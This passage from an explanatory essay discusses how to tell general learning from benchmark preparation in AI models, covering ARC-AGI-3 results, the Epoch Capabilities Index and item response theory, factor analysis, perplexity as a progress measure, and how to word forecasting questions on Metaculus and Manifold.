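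As with o3, only the company could measure how much the extra practice raised the score, by training a copy without it. Outsiders could instead collect a few dozen rule-discovery tasks, use human testers to match them for difficulty, and have people rate how closely each one resembles ARC-AGI-3. Some tasks should have no grid, such as working out the commands of an unfamiliar machine. If Opus 5 reasons better in general, its lead over Opus 4.8 should be about as large on the least similar tasks as on the most similar. If the lead comes from practice on the genre, it should be smaller on less similar tasks. The outsiders would have to fix the ratings before seeing any scores, because otherwise they could too easily call every failed task "dissimilar".

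Keeping the tasks secret would help show whether a high score reflects general learning. *Mystery Game Puzzles*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, has models choose the best move in 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI doesn't disclose which game it is, so developers can't easily prepare their models for it. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how unfamiliar the variant is.

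GPT-6 Astra's scores raise the same doubt as Opus 5's. With the Standard harness, Astra scored about twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, but it scored slightly lower on the first five levels of Witness. Both models played the same Witness games, so the games' difficulty can't explain why the ranking reversed. Astra finished more games in full, so it may be the better planner. Witness scores also depend on the harness, which could suit one model more than the other. Still, Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3 is poor evidence that it is twice as good as Opus 5 at discovering rules in general.

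### When the test is solved

OpenAI said in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", and Live Science reported that the company claimed the AGI era had begun. ARC Prize called Astra a step change in what leading models can do and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said it wasn't claiming the model was AGI. It noted that it had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that solving the test would not prove AGI.

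A harder test followed both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 when models got close to solving them. This may prompt the complaint that no result will ever count as success if the makers can always write another test, which is McCorduck's AI effect again.

ARC Prize replies that the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human learning efficiency, across every skill a person can acquire. If that is the aim, one kind of task that people learn easily and a model doesn't is enough to show a gap, but solving any single test can't show that the gap has closed.

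That reasoning is sound, and ARC Prize stated its position beforehand, so the charge of changing the goal after the fact mostly fails for ARC-AGI-3. The complaint is fairer about the name, because people may take a pass to mean AGI. Critics can also fairly ask what would end the series. If the gap consists of tasks that people learn easily and AI doesn't, it closes when designers search hard for such tasks and can't find any. ARC Prize could measure this by publishing the share of its candidate tasks that current models already solve. Readers would learn more from a rise in that share from 20% to 95% over a few years than from another launch score near zero.

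Future tests may strengthen the complaint. ARC Prize says it is considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves AI systems, and open-ended innovation. Few people can do AI research or invent something important, so a model that failed such a test might fall short only of exceptional people. That is a different gap from the one ARC-AGI-1 exposed in 2019.

### Patterns of scores

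| Pattern | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|
| High score on public tasks only | The system can do these tasks. Preparation explains the score as well as learning does. |
| High score on hidden tasks in a familiar format | The system handles new instances, but may have practised the format. |
| Right answers with rules that depend on accidents of the examples | The score overstates how much the system has understood. |
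| Intended rules with wrong answers | The system has trouble reading or producing the answer, and the score understates its understanding. |
| One test grid solved in most puzzles, all ten in few | The system has partial rules or makes frequent slips. |
| Large rise when the tester supplies the rules | The system's main difficulty was discovering them. |
| Large gain on one test, small gain on a similar one | At least part of the gain is probably specific to the first test. |
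| Similar gains on many unfamiliar tasks, including some unlike any published test | The system has probably become better at learning in general. |

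## Combining many tests into one estimate of ability

Similar gains on many tests are better evidence of a general ability than a large gain on one, but researchers still have to combine the scores. A plain average is misleading because the tests differ in difficulty and most models have been tested on only some of them. Researchers instead treat ability as a latent variable, which they cannot observe directly but infer from the scores. If developers can train for all of the tests, however, the estimate may measure accumulated skill rather than general learning ability.

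### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams, gives each test-taker an ability and each question, or item, a difficulty. In a common version:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The chance of success is the logistic function of a × (ability − difficulty). It rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve and is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty. The number a sets how steep the curve is.

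Suppose system A has an ability of 0 and system B has an ability of 2. Both take the same three items, each with *a* = 1.

| Item | Difficulty | A's chance | B's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −3 | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Medium | 1 | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| Hard | 5 | 0.7% | 4.7% |

If an examiner doesn't know which system took the test, a pass on the easy item barely helps identify it, because both systems nearly always pass. A failure is about seven times as likely to come from A as from B. On the hard item, a failure barely helps, and a pass is about seven times as likely to come from B as from A. Failures on the easy item and passes on the hard one are rare, however. The medium item gives weaker evidence, 2.7 to 1, but gives it whether the system passes or fails, so it is the most useful of the three on average. If its a were 3, A would pass 5% of the time and B 95%, and that item alone would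 nearly be enough to identify the system.

In practice nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand. A computer searches for the set of numbers that best fits everyone's results.

The formula has no term for preparation. The table of stored answers passes all three items, and a higher ability always makes a perfect score more likely, so the ability that best fits its results is infinite.

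### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) applies nearly the same formula to AI models. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed the method with funding from Google DeepMind, and it is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It treats a whole benchmark as one item and uses a model's average score in place of its chance of success, because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

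They started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with three or fewer scores. The fitting procedure starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts all of these numbers together to minimize the squared errors in the predicted scores, with a small penalty that discourages extreme values.

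A common scale depends on different models taking some of the same benchmarks. Suppose an older model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 50% on a harder one, while a newer model scores 88% on that harder one and 50% on a new one. If all the slopes are 1, the newer model is 2 units more able than the older one, and the new benchmark is 4.2 units harder than the old one, even though no model took both.

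Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change any of the predictions, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, which now uses 41 benchmarks, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, just before the release of GPT-6 Astra, had Claude Fable 5 in first place.

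| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (fixed) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (fixed) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. If that trend continued, the best model would score about 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176.

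However, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the modelling assumptions determine the distances between scores, as they do for IQ. A point on this scale is therefore not a unit like a degree Celsius. One could stretch the top half of the scale, change the shape of the curves to match, and predict exactly the same benchmark scores. The models would stay in the same order, but a claim that progress had doubled in speed might no longer hold.

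Claims that AI progress has sped up are common. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score became 90% faster in April 2024. Ho and colleagues had found a similar break, but their detection method also reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulated histories that had none. Better support comes from the time horizon published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration there, of 40%, in October 2024.

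### Why scores rise together

A single number can summarise forty benchmarks only because their results are highly correlated. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations. Companies may work on every field separately, for instance by buying training data for each, and release models that have improved at everything. Or there may be an underlying general capability, like IQ in people.

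Growth over time adds to the correlation in either case. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, children with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. Similarly, newer models are likely to have had more computing power and data than older ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that correlations are higher for benchmarks whose results span many years, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. To remove this effect, a researcher would compare models released within a few months of one another, as one would compare pupils of the same age.

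Epoch AI's evidence suggests that not all the progress came from separate work on each field. If it had, we wouldn't expect models to improve at tasks nobody has trained them to do. But they have got better at Epoch AI's puzzles from an undisclosed game, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. They also rebuild large pieces of software nearly as well in programming languages with little training data as in common ones.

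That flexibility doesn't seem to include learning from practice, at least in one test. In Epoch AI's EBR-bench, a model plays the same long, complicated board game repeatedly. The models play reasonably well from the start but have shown little or no improvement, whereas a person would normally get better with that much practice. So there may be a real general ability behind the ECI, but reasoning about a new problem is different from improving through experience, and the index can rise without models getting better at learning from experience.

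### Looking for the factors behind the scores

Factor analysis is a way to look for a small number of hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among scores on many tests. Psychologists use the name *g* for the quantity common to people's results on mental tests.

Early studies of language models disagreed on the number of factors behind test scores. *ADELE technical blog* recounts that Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić found only one. The blog also argues that factor analysis needs a set of tests that covers nearly all the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI may need a different one. The choice of models probably matters too, because if a study compares tiny models with huge ones, differences in overall strength will hide subtler ones.

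A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, used principal component analysis, a related method that finds the combinations of scores along which models differ most. To check which patterns could have arisen by chance, it compared the components with those found in random tables of the same size. One component was much larger than chance would produce, a second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

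The second component represents strength at long tasks that require taking actions, such as coding, combined with weakness at vision and mathematics. This profile is typical of Anthropic's Claude models. Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared the ECI's predictions with actual scores. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test that uses images, and Google's Gemini models did the reverse. They consider this weak evidence that the companies train for different things. The pattern is hard to see as a discovery about the structure of intelligence, since another company could change its models' strengths by buying more coding data.

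*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) adds release dates to the analysis, which covers 14 benchmarks and 39 models from 2019 to 2025. This is useful because a common factor can strengthen or weaken as developers change their methods, and an analysis that pools all the years can't show that change.

None of these methods can show from the scores alone that a factor is learning ability. The same scores give the same result whether developers trained for every test or for none, so how to interpret the factor is a question of construct validity.

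### Rating what a task demands

The ECI infers a benchmark's difficulty from how models perform on it, so it can't estimate the difficulty of a new benchmark until models have taken it. ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), published in *Nature* on April 1, 2026, assesses difficulty from the task itself. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), it rates tasks on 18 dimensions, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is.

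An evaluator can rate tasks on 18 dimensions, including how much knowledge and reasoning they demand. The question "What is the capital of France?" demands a little knowledge and hardly any reasoning, while a long logic puzzle about seating dinner guests demands a lot of reasoning and hardly any knowledge. Once a model has attempted many rated tasks, the evaluator can plot its success rate against the demand for reasoning and note the level at which the rate falls to 50%. Doing this for every dimension gives an ability profile. To forecast the model's result on a new task, the evaluator rates the task and compares its demands with the profile.

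Unlike a single score, a profile also helps explain why a model fails. A model that fails a physics problem may not know the physics or may lose track of a long calculation, and its results on other tasks can help show which. The study found that many benchmarks test abilities other than those they are meant to test. It also concluded that researchers who disagree about whether models can reason often use tests with very different levels of demand.

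The business school, which employs two of the study's authors, calls the predictions accurate for specific new tasks but gives no figure. A useful figure would compare the profile's predictions with those of a much simpler method, such as assuming that the model will do as well on a new task as it did on the last similar benchmark. The figure would also depend on how new the tasks were, because predicting results on held-back questions from a familiar benchmark is much easier than predicting them for a kind of task missing from the data.

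Of the ratings, unusualness is the most closely related to learning. If two models do equally well on ordinary tasks, but one gets much worse as tasks become more unusual while their other demands stay the same, that model probably relies more on preparation. However, an ARC puzzle that looks unusual to a rater may be routine for a model that has practised on a million of them.

### Predicting text as a measure of progress

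All of these methods depend on people continuing to write tests. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that stays the same as models improve. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that companies should track how well their base models predict text. A base model is the model a company has after pretraining, before training it further to follow instructions or reason.

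To calculate log-perplexity, the tester takes a text the model has not trained on and records the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it. Log-perplexity is the negative of the average logarithm of these probabilities, so lower is better. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, its log-perplexity would be 0.69, using natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Equivalent constant probability |
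|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

OpenAI measured these values on its own internal code. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the same data, splits text into tokens the same way, and reported its own figure. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he didn't set a first limit or a date.

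OpenAI concedes that measuring a model's error in predicting text has four weaknesses. Companies use different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Predicting text is not itself a task anyone cares about. Nobody knows the lowest possible error, because some of any text is unpredictable. And the measure doesn't capture progress made after pretraining, including the reasoning a model does before it answers.

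The perplexity values plotted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the same period, the ECI rose from 126 to 153. Perplexity therefore missed nearly all the progress that the ECI recorded. Part of the discrepancy may be an artefact, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between those models and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a better model could get the same score. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has suggested measuring the error per byte of text instead, which would remove that problem.

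Pachocki's main evidence is that important new abilities appeared as the number fell. But the company was improving many other things at the same time, and he acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value. One burst of mathematical results near 0.76 is weak evidence that another will come near 0.69.

Predicting text with low perplexity is also a skill. A developer can lower a model's perplexity by training it on more text, but Chollet's formula would count that experience against the model. A tester could come somewhat closer to measuring learning by giving a model a large, unfamiliar body of code and comparing how well it predicts the code near the beginning and near the end. A model that learns the project's conventions as it reads should predict the later code better, but this improvement would not show up in an average over the whole text.

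### When the common factor is training effort

Suppose a company doubles its spending on practice material in every field that has a benchmark, and all its scores rise together. Factor analysis finds one strong factor, and an index built on it goes up. The factor is real, since it predicts how the company's models will do on other tests of those fields, but it tracks spending on practice material.

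AI companies, unlike most people who sit an intelligence test, can prepare for every test at once. Epoch AI accepts that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, and says there is some evidence that companies that release their models' weights optimise more aggressively. Results on the secret puzzles suggest that the factor isn't only a measure of this preparation, but they don't show how much preparation contributes to it. Forecasters, and people trading in a market that pays out on such an estimate, would want to know.

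Tests of unfamiliar tasks could help to answer this, but one more benchmark among 41 would barely change the index. The original ARC test is already included, and developers have now practised its format. ARC-AGI-3 is a better check. The table compares official scores on its hidden games with the ECI values from September 1.

| Model | ECI, with 90% interval | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3 to 165.8) | About 20% |
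| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 (158.9 to 164.7) | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 (158.7 to 164.4) | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 (156.4 to 161.5) | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 (154.1 to 157.7) | 0.18% |

Models with a higher ECI generally do better at the games, as expected if the index reflects something general. But the top three models are indistinguishable on the index, and their game scores differ by a factor of nearly four. An index based on a single ability would predict almost the same game score for all three and treat the difference as error.

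Any information about learning would be in that error, but other factors affect it too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower because the official harness discarded its reasoning, and Opus 5 may have trained on similar games. A test also can't provide information about learning while every model fails it. From the near-zero scores at ARC-AGI-3's launch, a statistical fit could have shown only that the games were very hard for the models.

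Adding many such tests would give them more influence, but the total would still mix learning with everything else. It would also depend on how the designers divided their work into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information.

A separate index for unfamiliar tasks would be more informative. Epoch AI already publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, and requires at least two benchmarks in a field. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. Someone could build a similar index from ARC-AGI-3, Witness and other tests of rule discovery. If one model scored 162 in general but 152 on unfamiliar tasks, and another scored 156 on both, more of the first model's skill would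 probably come from preparation.

Epoch AI scales each of these indexes to the same level as the general ECI, so the comparison can show which models are relatively good at unfamiliar tasks, but it can't show that all the models are bad at such tasks. Showing that would require results from people on the same tests.

The unfamiliar tests would also need regular replacement, and the statistical model can then count the effect of practice as a difference in difficulty. Suppose an AI model scores 88% on an old test, partly because of practice, and 50% on its replacement. With slopes of 1, the fit attributes the whole drop to the new test being 2 units harder. If practice on the old format accounted for half of the drop, the new test is only 1 unit harder. The fit would overstate its difficulty, and a model that had never practised on either test would get too much credit for passing it. To avoid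 this, the index's maintainers would have to link the two tests using test-takers that had not prepared for the old one, such as people trying both for the first time or small networks trained from random weights.

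## Writing forecasting questions about general learning

A forecasting question about general learning needs an event that clearly happens or doesn't, and written rules for deciding whether it happened, called resolution criteria. These rules matter more than the question's title because people forecast the event the rules describe.

### The "weakly general AI" question

About 1,800 people have answered Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) on Metaculus, a site where users forecast for points instead of money. The original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system that can do four things that a typical college-educated person could do.

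The single-system clause requires the system to be "unified" enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or name objects while it plays a video game. This rules out four separate programs behind one menu, but it doesn't limit how developers prepare the system. The requirement was difficult to meet in 2020, when programs that played Atari games generally couldn't hold a conversation. One language model can now attempt all four tasks. The clause leaves unclear whether a model that writes and runs a separate game-playing program still counts as one system.

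Two of the four tasks measure skill alone. One is a Turing test, in which judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart. The test must be of the type used to award the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer runs, so someone would have to organise a replacement. The other is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the case because it is too big." Its designers hoped that no program could answer from statistics about which words go together. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that such statistics have worked far better than anyone anticipated.

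The SAT clause does limit the system's training. The system has to match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers. It may train on other mathematics problems if they are "arguably distinct from SAT exams". This clause has become both too strict and too lenient. Language models train on so much web text that they have almost certainly seen more than ten papers, and a trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* pointed out that no company will remove them just to satisfy Metaculus. Read literally, the clause probably disqualifies the AI systems that, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), got perfect scores at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. But a developer could train a model on a million invented SAT-style problems and still claim to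 meet the clause by calling them distinct.

The last clause is closest to Chollet's definition, because it limits practice on the task itself. The system must learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play, about 50 times the limit in Atari 100k. This limit still works for a network that starts with random weights, but it works badly for a language model, which may have been trained on walkthroughs of the game. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) cuts the limit to 30 minutes, but that doesn't help, because a model trained on walkthroughs needs less practice anyway.

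Someone also has to show that a system meets the criteria, either through a demonstration or through a "confident credible statement by its developers". The second option lets a company with an interest in the answer settle the question. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The forecast therefore combines what AI can do, whether anyone will test a system on Montezuma's Revenge, and how leniently three people will judge the SAT papers.

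The Manifold market on "weak AGI" left out such clauses and ran into problems. Its creator planned to rely on agreement among industry experts to settle the question, and one trader objected that this was like asking car salesmen how good the car is. The creator was also betting on the market, even though he would later judge it. He said he expected weak AGI to arrive but was betting on NO because he doubted that the experts would recognise it.

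### The "first general AI" question

Metaculus has a harder companion question about the "first general AI". One criterion, according to The Decoder, is a two-hour Turing test in which the judge tries to expose the machine and can use more than text. The others are assembling a model car from instructions, answering exam questions in many subjects and writing programs.

These tasks require more skill than the SAT and an old video game, but the question doesn't limit training. It tests learning only if a judge chooses to test it, for instance by inventing a card game during the two hours and teaching it to both contestants. According to the copy of the rules in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system*, a committee of the question's author and two experts can also settle the question without a demonstration. This reduces the risk that a capable system goes unrecognised because nobody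 ran the tests, but gives more weight to the committee's opinion.

Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is about whether the system that resolves the Metaculus question will deserve to be called AGI. Its creator worried that a "rigid model" unable to develop new capabilities for itself might qualify. The market stood at 76% in April 2026, though with only a handful of traders.

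The latest medians come from Metaculus in late October 2026. The brackets give the middle half of the community's forecast.

| Date | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| June 20, 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
| October 26, 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

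Both medians moved much earlier between June and October, a period that includes the release of GPT-6 Astra. The October range for weakly general AI starts on September 23, 2026, so about a quarter of the forecast probability was on dates that had already passed. Those dates could still be correct, because the question settles on the date when a qualifying system first became public. Some forecasters may think that one already exists, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

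### Three questions on Manifold

Manifold is a prediction market where people mostly trade with play money. Anyone can write a question there, and the author usually decides how it resolves, so the comments often show how the wording fails.

Manifold's *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game* asked whether, before 2026, an AI would reach human level after an hour in a type of game it hadn't trained on. If it was unclear whether an AI had reached that level, the question's creator would ask three people who knew the game and follow the majority. The market's probability was 39% in April 2025.

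This is a good question about learning, but traders soon found gaps in it. One asked whether an AI would count if it mastered Civilization but got stuck on StarCraft, when both were new to it. The creator said it would, so a single success was enough, and a developer could try many games and report the best result. The same trader asked about a model that had never trained on any game. The creator answered that any game would count if it was different enough from the training material. For a model trained on much of the web, it is unclear which games that rules out. An "hour" is also unclear for a program that can speed up a game, pause it or play a hundred copies at once. Metaculus's wording, which refers to the "equivalent" of real-time play, is better on this point.

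A commenter on *Oh no, OpenAI hasn't been meaningfully advancing the frontier*, apparently discussing this market, put the probability at about 30% but was tempted to bet lower. Somebody would have to train the AI, find or invent a genre it hadn't seen, and stage the demonstration within nine months. The price therefore partly reflected how likely anyone was to organise the test. The near-zero scores at ARC-AGI-3's launch suggest that NO was the right answer for the end of 2025, though the official harness may have lowered the models' scores.

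The second question, Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, was about a far more definite event. It required a score of at least 85% on the private ARC set, and its creator promised to keep that threshold even if the organisers changed the prize. The market probability was 49% in December 2024.

The promise fixed the percentage but not the set of puzzles, and in 2025 the organisers replaced ARC-AGI-1 with the harder ARC-AGI-2. One trader thought that such a switch would be unfair to people who had worked on solutions. Another noted that the prize excluded closed models, so a separate market was opened that allowed them. The exclusion mattered because the preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles that same December but did not qualify for any prize. Nobody claimed the prize in 2025, when the top entry scored 24%, so the answer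 was NO. Even a YES would have been weak evidence of general learning, since a narrow solver trained on ARC puzzles could win the prize.

Manifold's *Will the ARC Prize Foundation succeed at making a new benchmark* (2025) asked whether the foundation would announce a new test in 2025 on which the best AI result within three months was less than half the human level. Because the question named no task, it was about the remaining gap between people and AI, and developers couldn't train for a test that didn't exist yet.

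The question's weak point was the human level. When ARC-AGI-2 came out, the creator had to choose a figure for it and took 60%, the average given in a news report, which put the bar at 30%. He could also have defended 100%, the foundation's figure for a panel of people, which would have put the bar at 50%. He also decided to ignore limits on computing costs, which made the question easier for AI. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% that May, far below either bar, so the rules pointed to YES with either baseline.

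The three-month window mattered more, since GPT-5.2 had reached 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 by the end of 2025 and a nine-month window would have given the opposite answer. ARC-AGI-3 had a similar history. The average person scores about half under its formula, which would put the bar near 25%, and Claude Opus 5 passed that about four months after the launch. It would be better to ask how many months pass before AI reaches the bar, because a duration gives more information than a yes or no.

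One trader raised the more basic objection that it is very easy to find tasks that language models fail, such as spotting five changes between two long, almost identical texts. Failing such a task might reveal a weakness in reading rather than in learning, so a question about the remaining gap still needs a rule for which kinds of test count.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage instead tried to cover general ability with a list of ten tasks. Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic of generative AI, bet that AI will not be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, bet that it will. Brundage pays ten times as much if he loses as Marcus does, so he would need to be more than about 91% confident (10 ÷ 11) to expect to make money.

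The tasks include writing short biographies without made-up facts, discussing a new film, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Others require books, screenplays and discoveries good enough for a Pulitzer, an Oscar and a Nobel Prize. Only one task is directly about learning speed. It requires picking up the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.

Readers objected that hardly any human could do the prize-winning tasks, and they are right if the bet is meant to measure human-level generality. Marcus wins if AI fails more than two tasks, so failing these three would be enough. One reader noted that a specialised system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might handle the scientific discovery. Unless the bet requires a single system, eight narrow systems could win it together.

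Another reader asked about flukes. If a model invents a legal case in 90% of its briefs, it still has a 65% chance of producing at least one clean brief in ten attempts, so a single success shows very little. Code length is also a poor measure of difficulty, since 10,000 lines of one language can contain far more logic than 10,000 lines of another. When asked about ambiguous films, Marcus said that the judges have broad discretion. That lets them reject flukes and trivial programs, but traders in the markets on this bet therefore have to predict the judges' decisions.

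In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* (August 2026), Marcus wrote that he would be surprised if the model scored even five out of ten. He argued that mathematics is a special case because developers can check answers automatically and generate endless correct examples. He has a stake in the bet, but his argument is a good reason to use a varied list of tasks.

### What the record of forecasts shows

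The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. elifland's *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score* (2022) covered the hard part of QuALITY, a test of reading long texts. The community forecast 80.6 for January 2025, but the result was 69.7. The shortfall may be due as much to unsubmitted scores as to the models' ability, because a capable model doesn't raise the record unless someone submits its score.

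Forecasters on the "weakly general AI" question first expected far too little progress, then seem to have expected the question to settle too soon. The Decoder reported that the median forecast fell from about 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042 about two years later, and then to 2026. When the Manifold market on "weak AGI" opened, the Metaculus median was October 18, 2025. That date passed without a settlement, and the latest median is nearly two years after it. The untested clauses could explain part of the second error.

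These few cases can't establish a general bias, and more questions on the same subject would help less than independent ones. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* warns that correlated questions reveal less about forecasting skill. If reasoning models unexpectedly raise the scores on ten benchmarks, a forecaster who didn't predict the increases has made roughly one mistake rather than ten.

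### From a weak draft to a sound question

The draft question "Will an AI learn new games as well as a human by the end of 2028?" leaves most of its terms open to dispute. A company could claim YES with a model that was trained on similar games, given a month of practice and compared with a tired volunteer.

**The rules should name the model before anyone writes the tasks.** In Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders argued over whether a good result on the 2024 exam could count for a model trained after it. One pointed out that such a model could have both the questions and the answers in its training data. One objective way to choose the model is to take whichever leads the Epoch Capabilities Index on January 31, 2028. The drawback is that the model will be almost a year old at the deadline, and a better learner released in March won't count. The company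 also has to confirm that it hasn't changed the model, which outsiders can't easily check.

**An independent panel writes the tasks.** Five designers with no financial stake in any AI company write 20 games after that date, five in each of four formats. Only one format may use coloured grids. To pass, the model must succeed at at least 15 games, including three or more in each format, so a system that can only solve grid puzzles fails. The panel needs several months, and it still has to judge whether a game counts as new.

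**Practice limits counted in moves.** Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists survey questions that base the practice limit on human experience. One was when AI would beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played, about 50,000. For a new game, the model and the human players can each get 500 moves, which avoids the problem with limiting practice by the hour. But moves aren't equivalent across games, and the cap doesn't limit how long the model thinks, so the testers should publish how much computing it used alongside the result.

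A question can compare the model with people playing for the first time. Thirty people try each game, and the model succeeds if it beats the median of everyone who started, counting those who gave up as failures. This avoids the argument over 60% and 100%. Recruiting players takes time, however. Their effort also depends on their pay, so the rules should state it.

The question writer also needs to check how often a model could meet or miss the thresholds by luck. If the games are independent, an average learner, with an even chance of beating the median player at each game, would pass the whole test about 1.6% of the time. A good learner, with an 80% chance at each game, would pass about 72% of the time and wrongly fail the other 28%. Using more games would reduce that error but cost more.

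**A question should state which harness is permitted.** ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, so a question asking whether the model would score at least 85%, without specifying a harness, would have had two defensible answers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes an enthusiast who had the model play the puzzle game with a modified tool. The tool gave the model the character's position and paused the game while the model computed its next move, and a human player gets neither advantage. The rules should allow settings that every customer could use on January 31, ban internet access and any code or prompts written for the test, and require that people and the model get the same information, though someone would still have to decide whether a borderline tool is general.

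A forecasting question should state how it resolves if nobody runs the test. For example, traders might give the model a 60% chance of passing if tested and the test a 50% chance of taking place. If the question resolves NO without a test, the price should be about 30 cents, which readers could easily mistake for doubt about the model. If traders get a refund instead, the price should be about 60 cents. But a company might cooperate only if it expects a good result, so the price with refunds would reflect the model's chances only in cases where the company agrees to the test.

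The best remedy is to pay for the test in advance. At ARC Prize's rates, 600 human attempts would cost at most about $11,400, and 20 games would cost about $6,800 at the price of Astra's best run. The designers' wages would be extra.

The finished question reads:

> Will the model that leads the Epoch Capabilities Index on January 31, 2028, beat the median first-time player at 15 or more of 20 new games in a test finished by December 31, 2028? The games come in four formats, with five games in each, and the model must also beat the median player at three or more games in every format. An independent panel writes the games after January 31 and keeps them secret until the test ends. The model and each of 30 people per game get 500 moves and the same information, and people who give up count as having failed. The model may use only settings and tools that every customer could use on January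 31. It has no internet access, and nobody may write code or prompts for the test. Three arbitrators, named before trading starts and barred from trading, settle disputes within 30 days. If no test finishes by the deadline, every trader gets a refund.

Questions could also be about improvement rather than a final score. Epoch AI has models play its long board game 10 or 30 times while keeping notes, and tells them to maximise their score on the last fifth of the games. An expert scored 20 out of 21, far above the models. Forecasters could predict whether a model's average score over the last six of 30 games will be at least four points higher than over the first six. Earlier preparation tends to raise both averages, so it can't easily produce this gap. But a developer could produce it by making the model play badly at first, so the rules would also need a minimum final score.

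### Why prices of distant questions mislead

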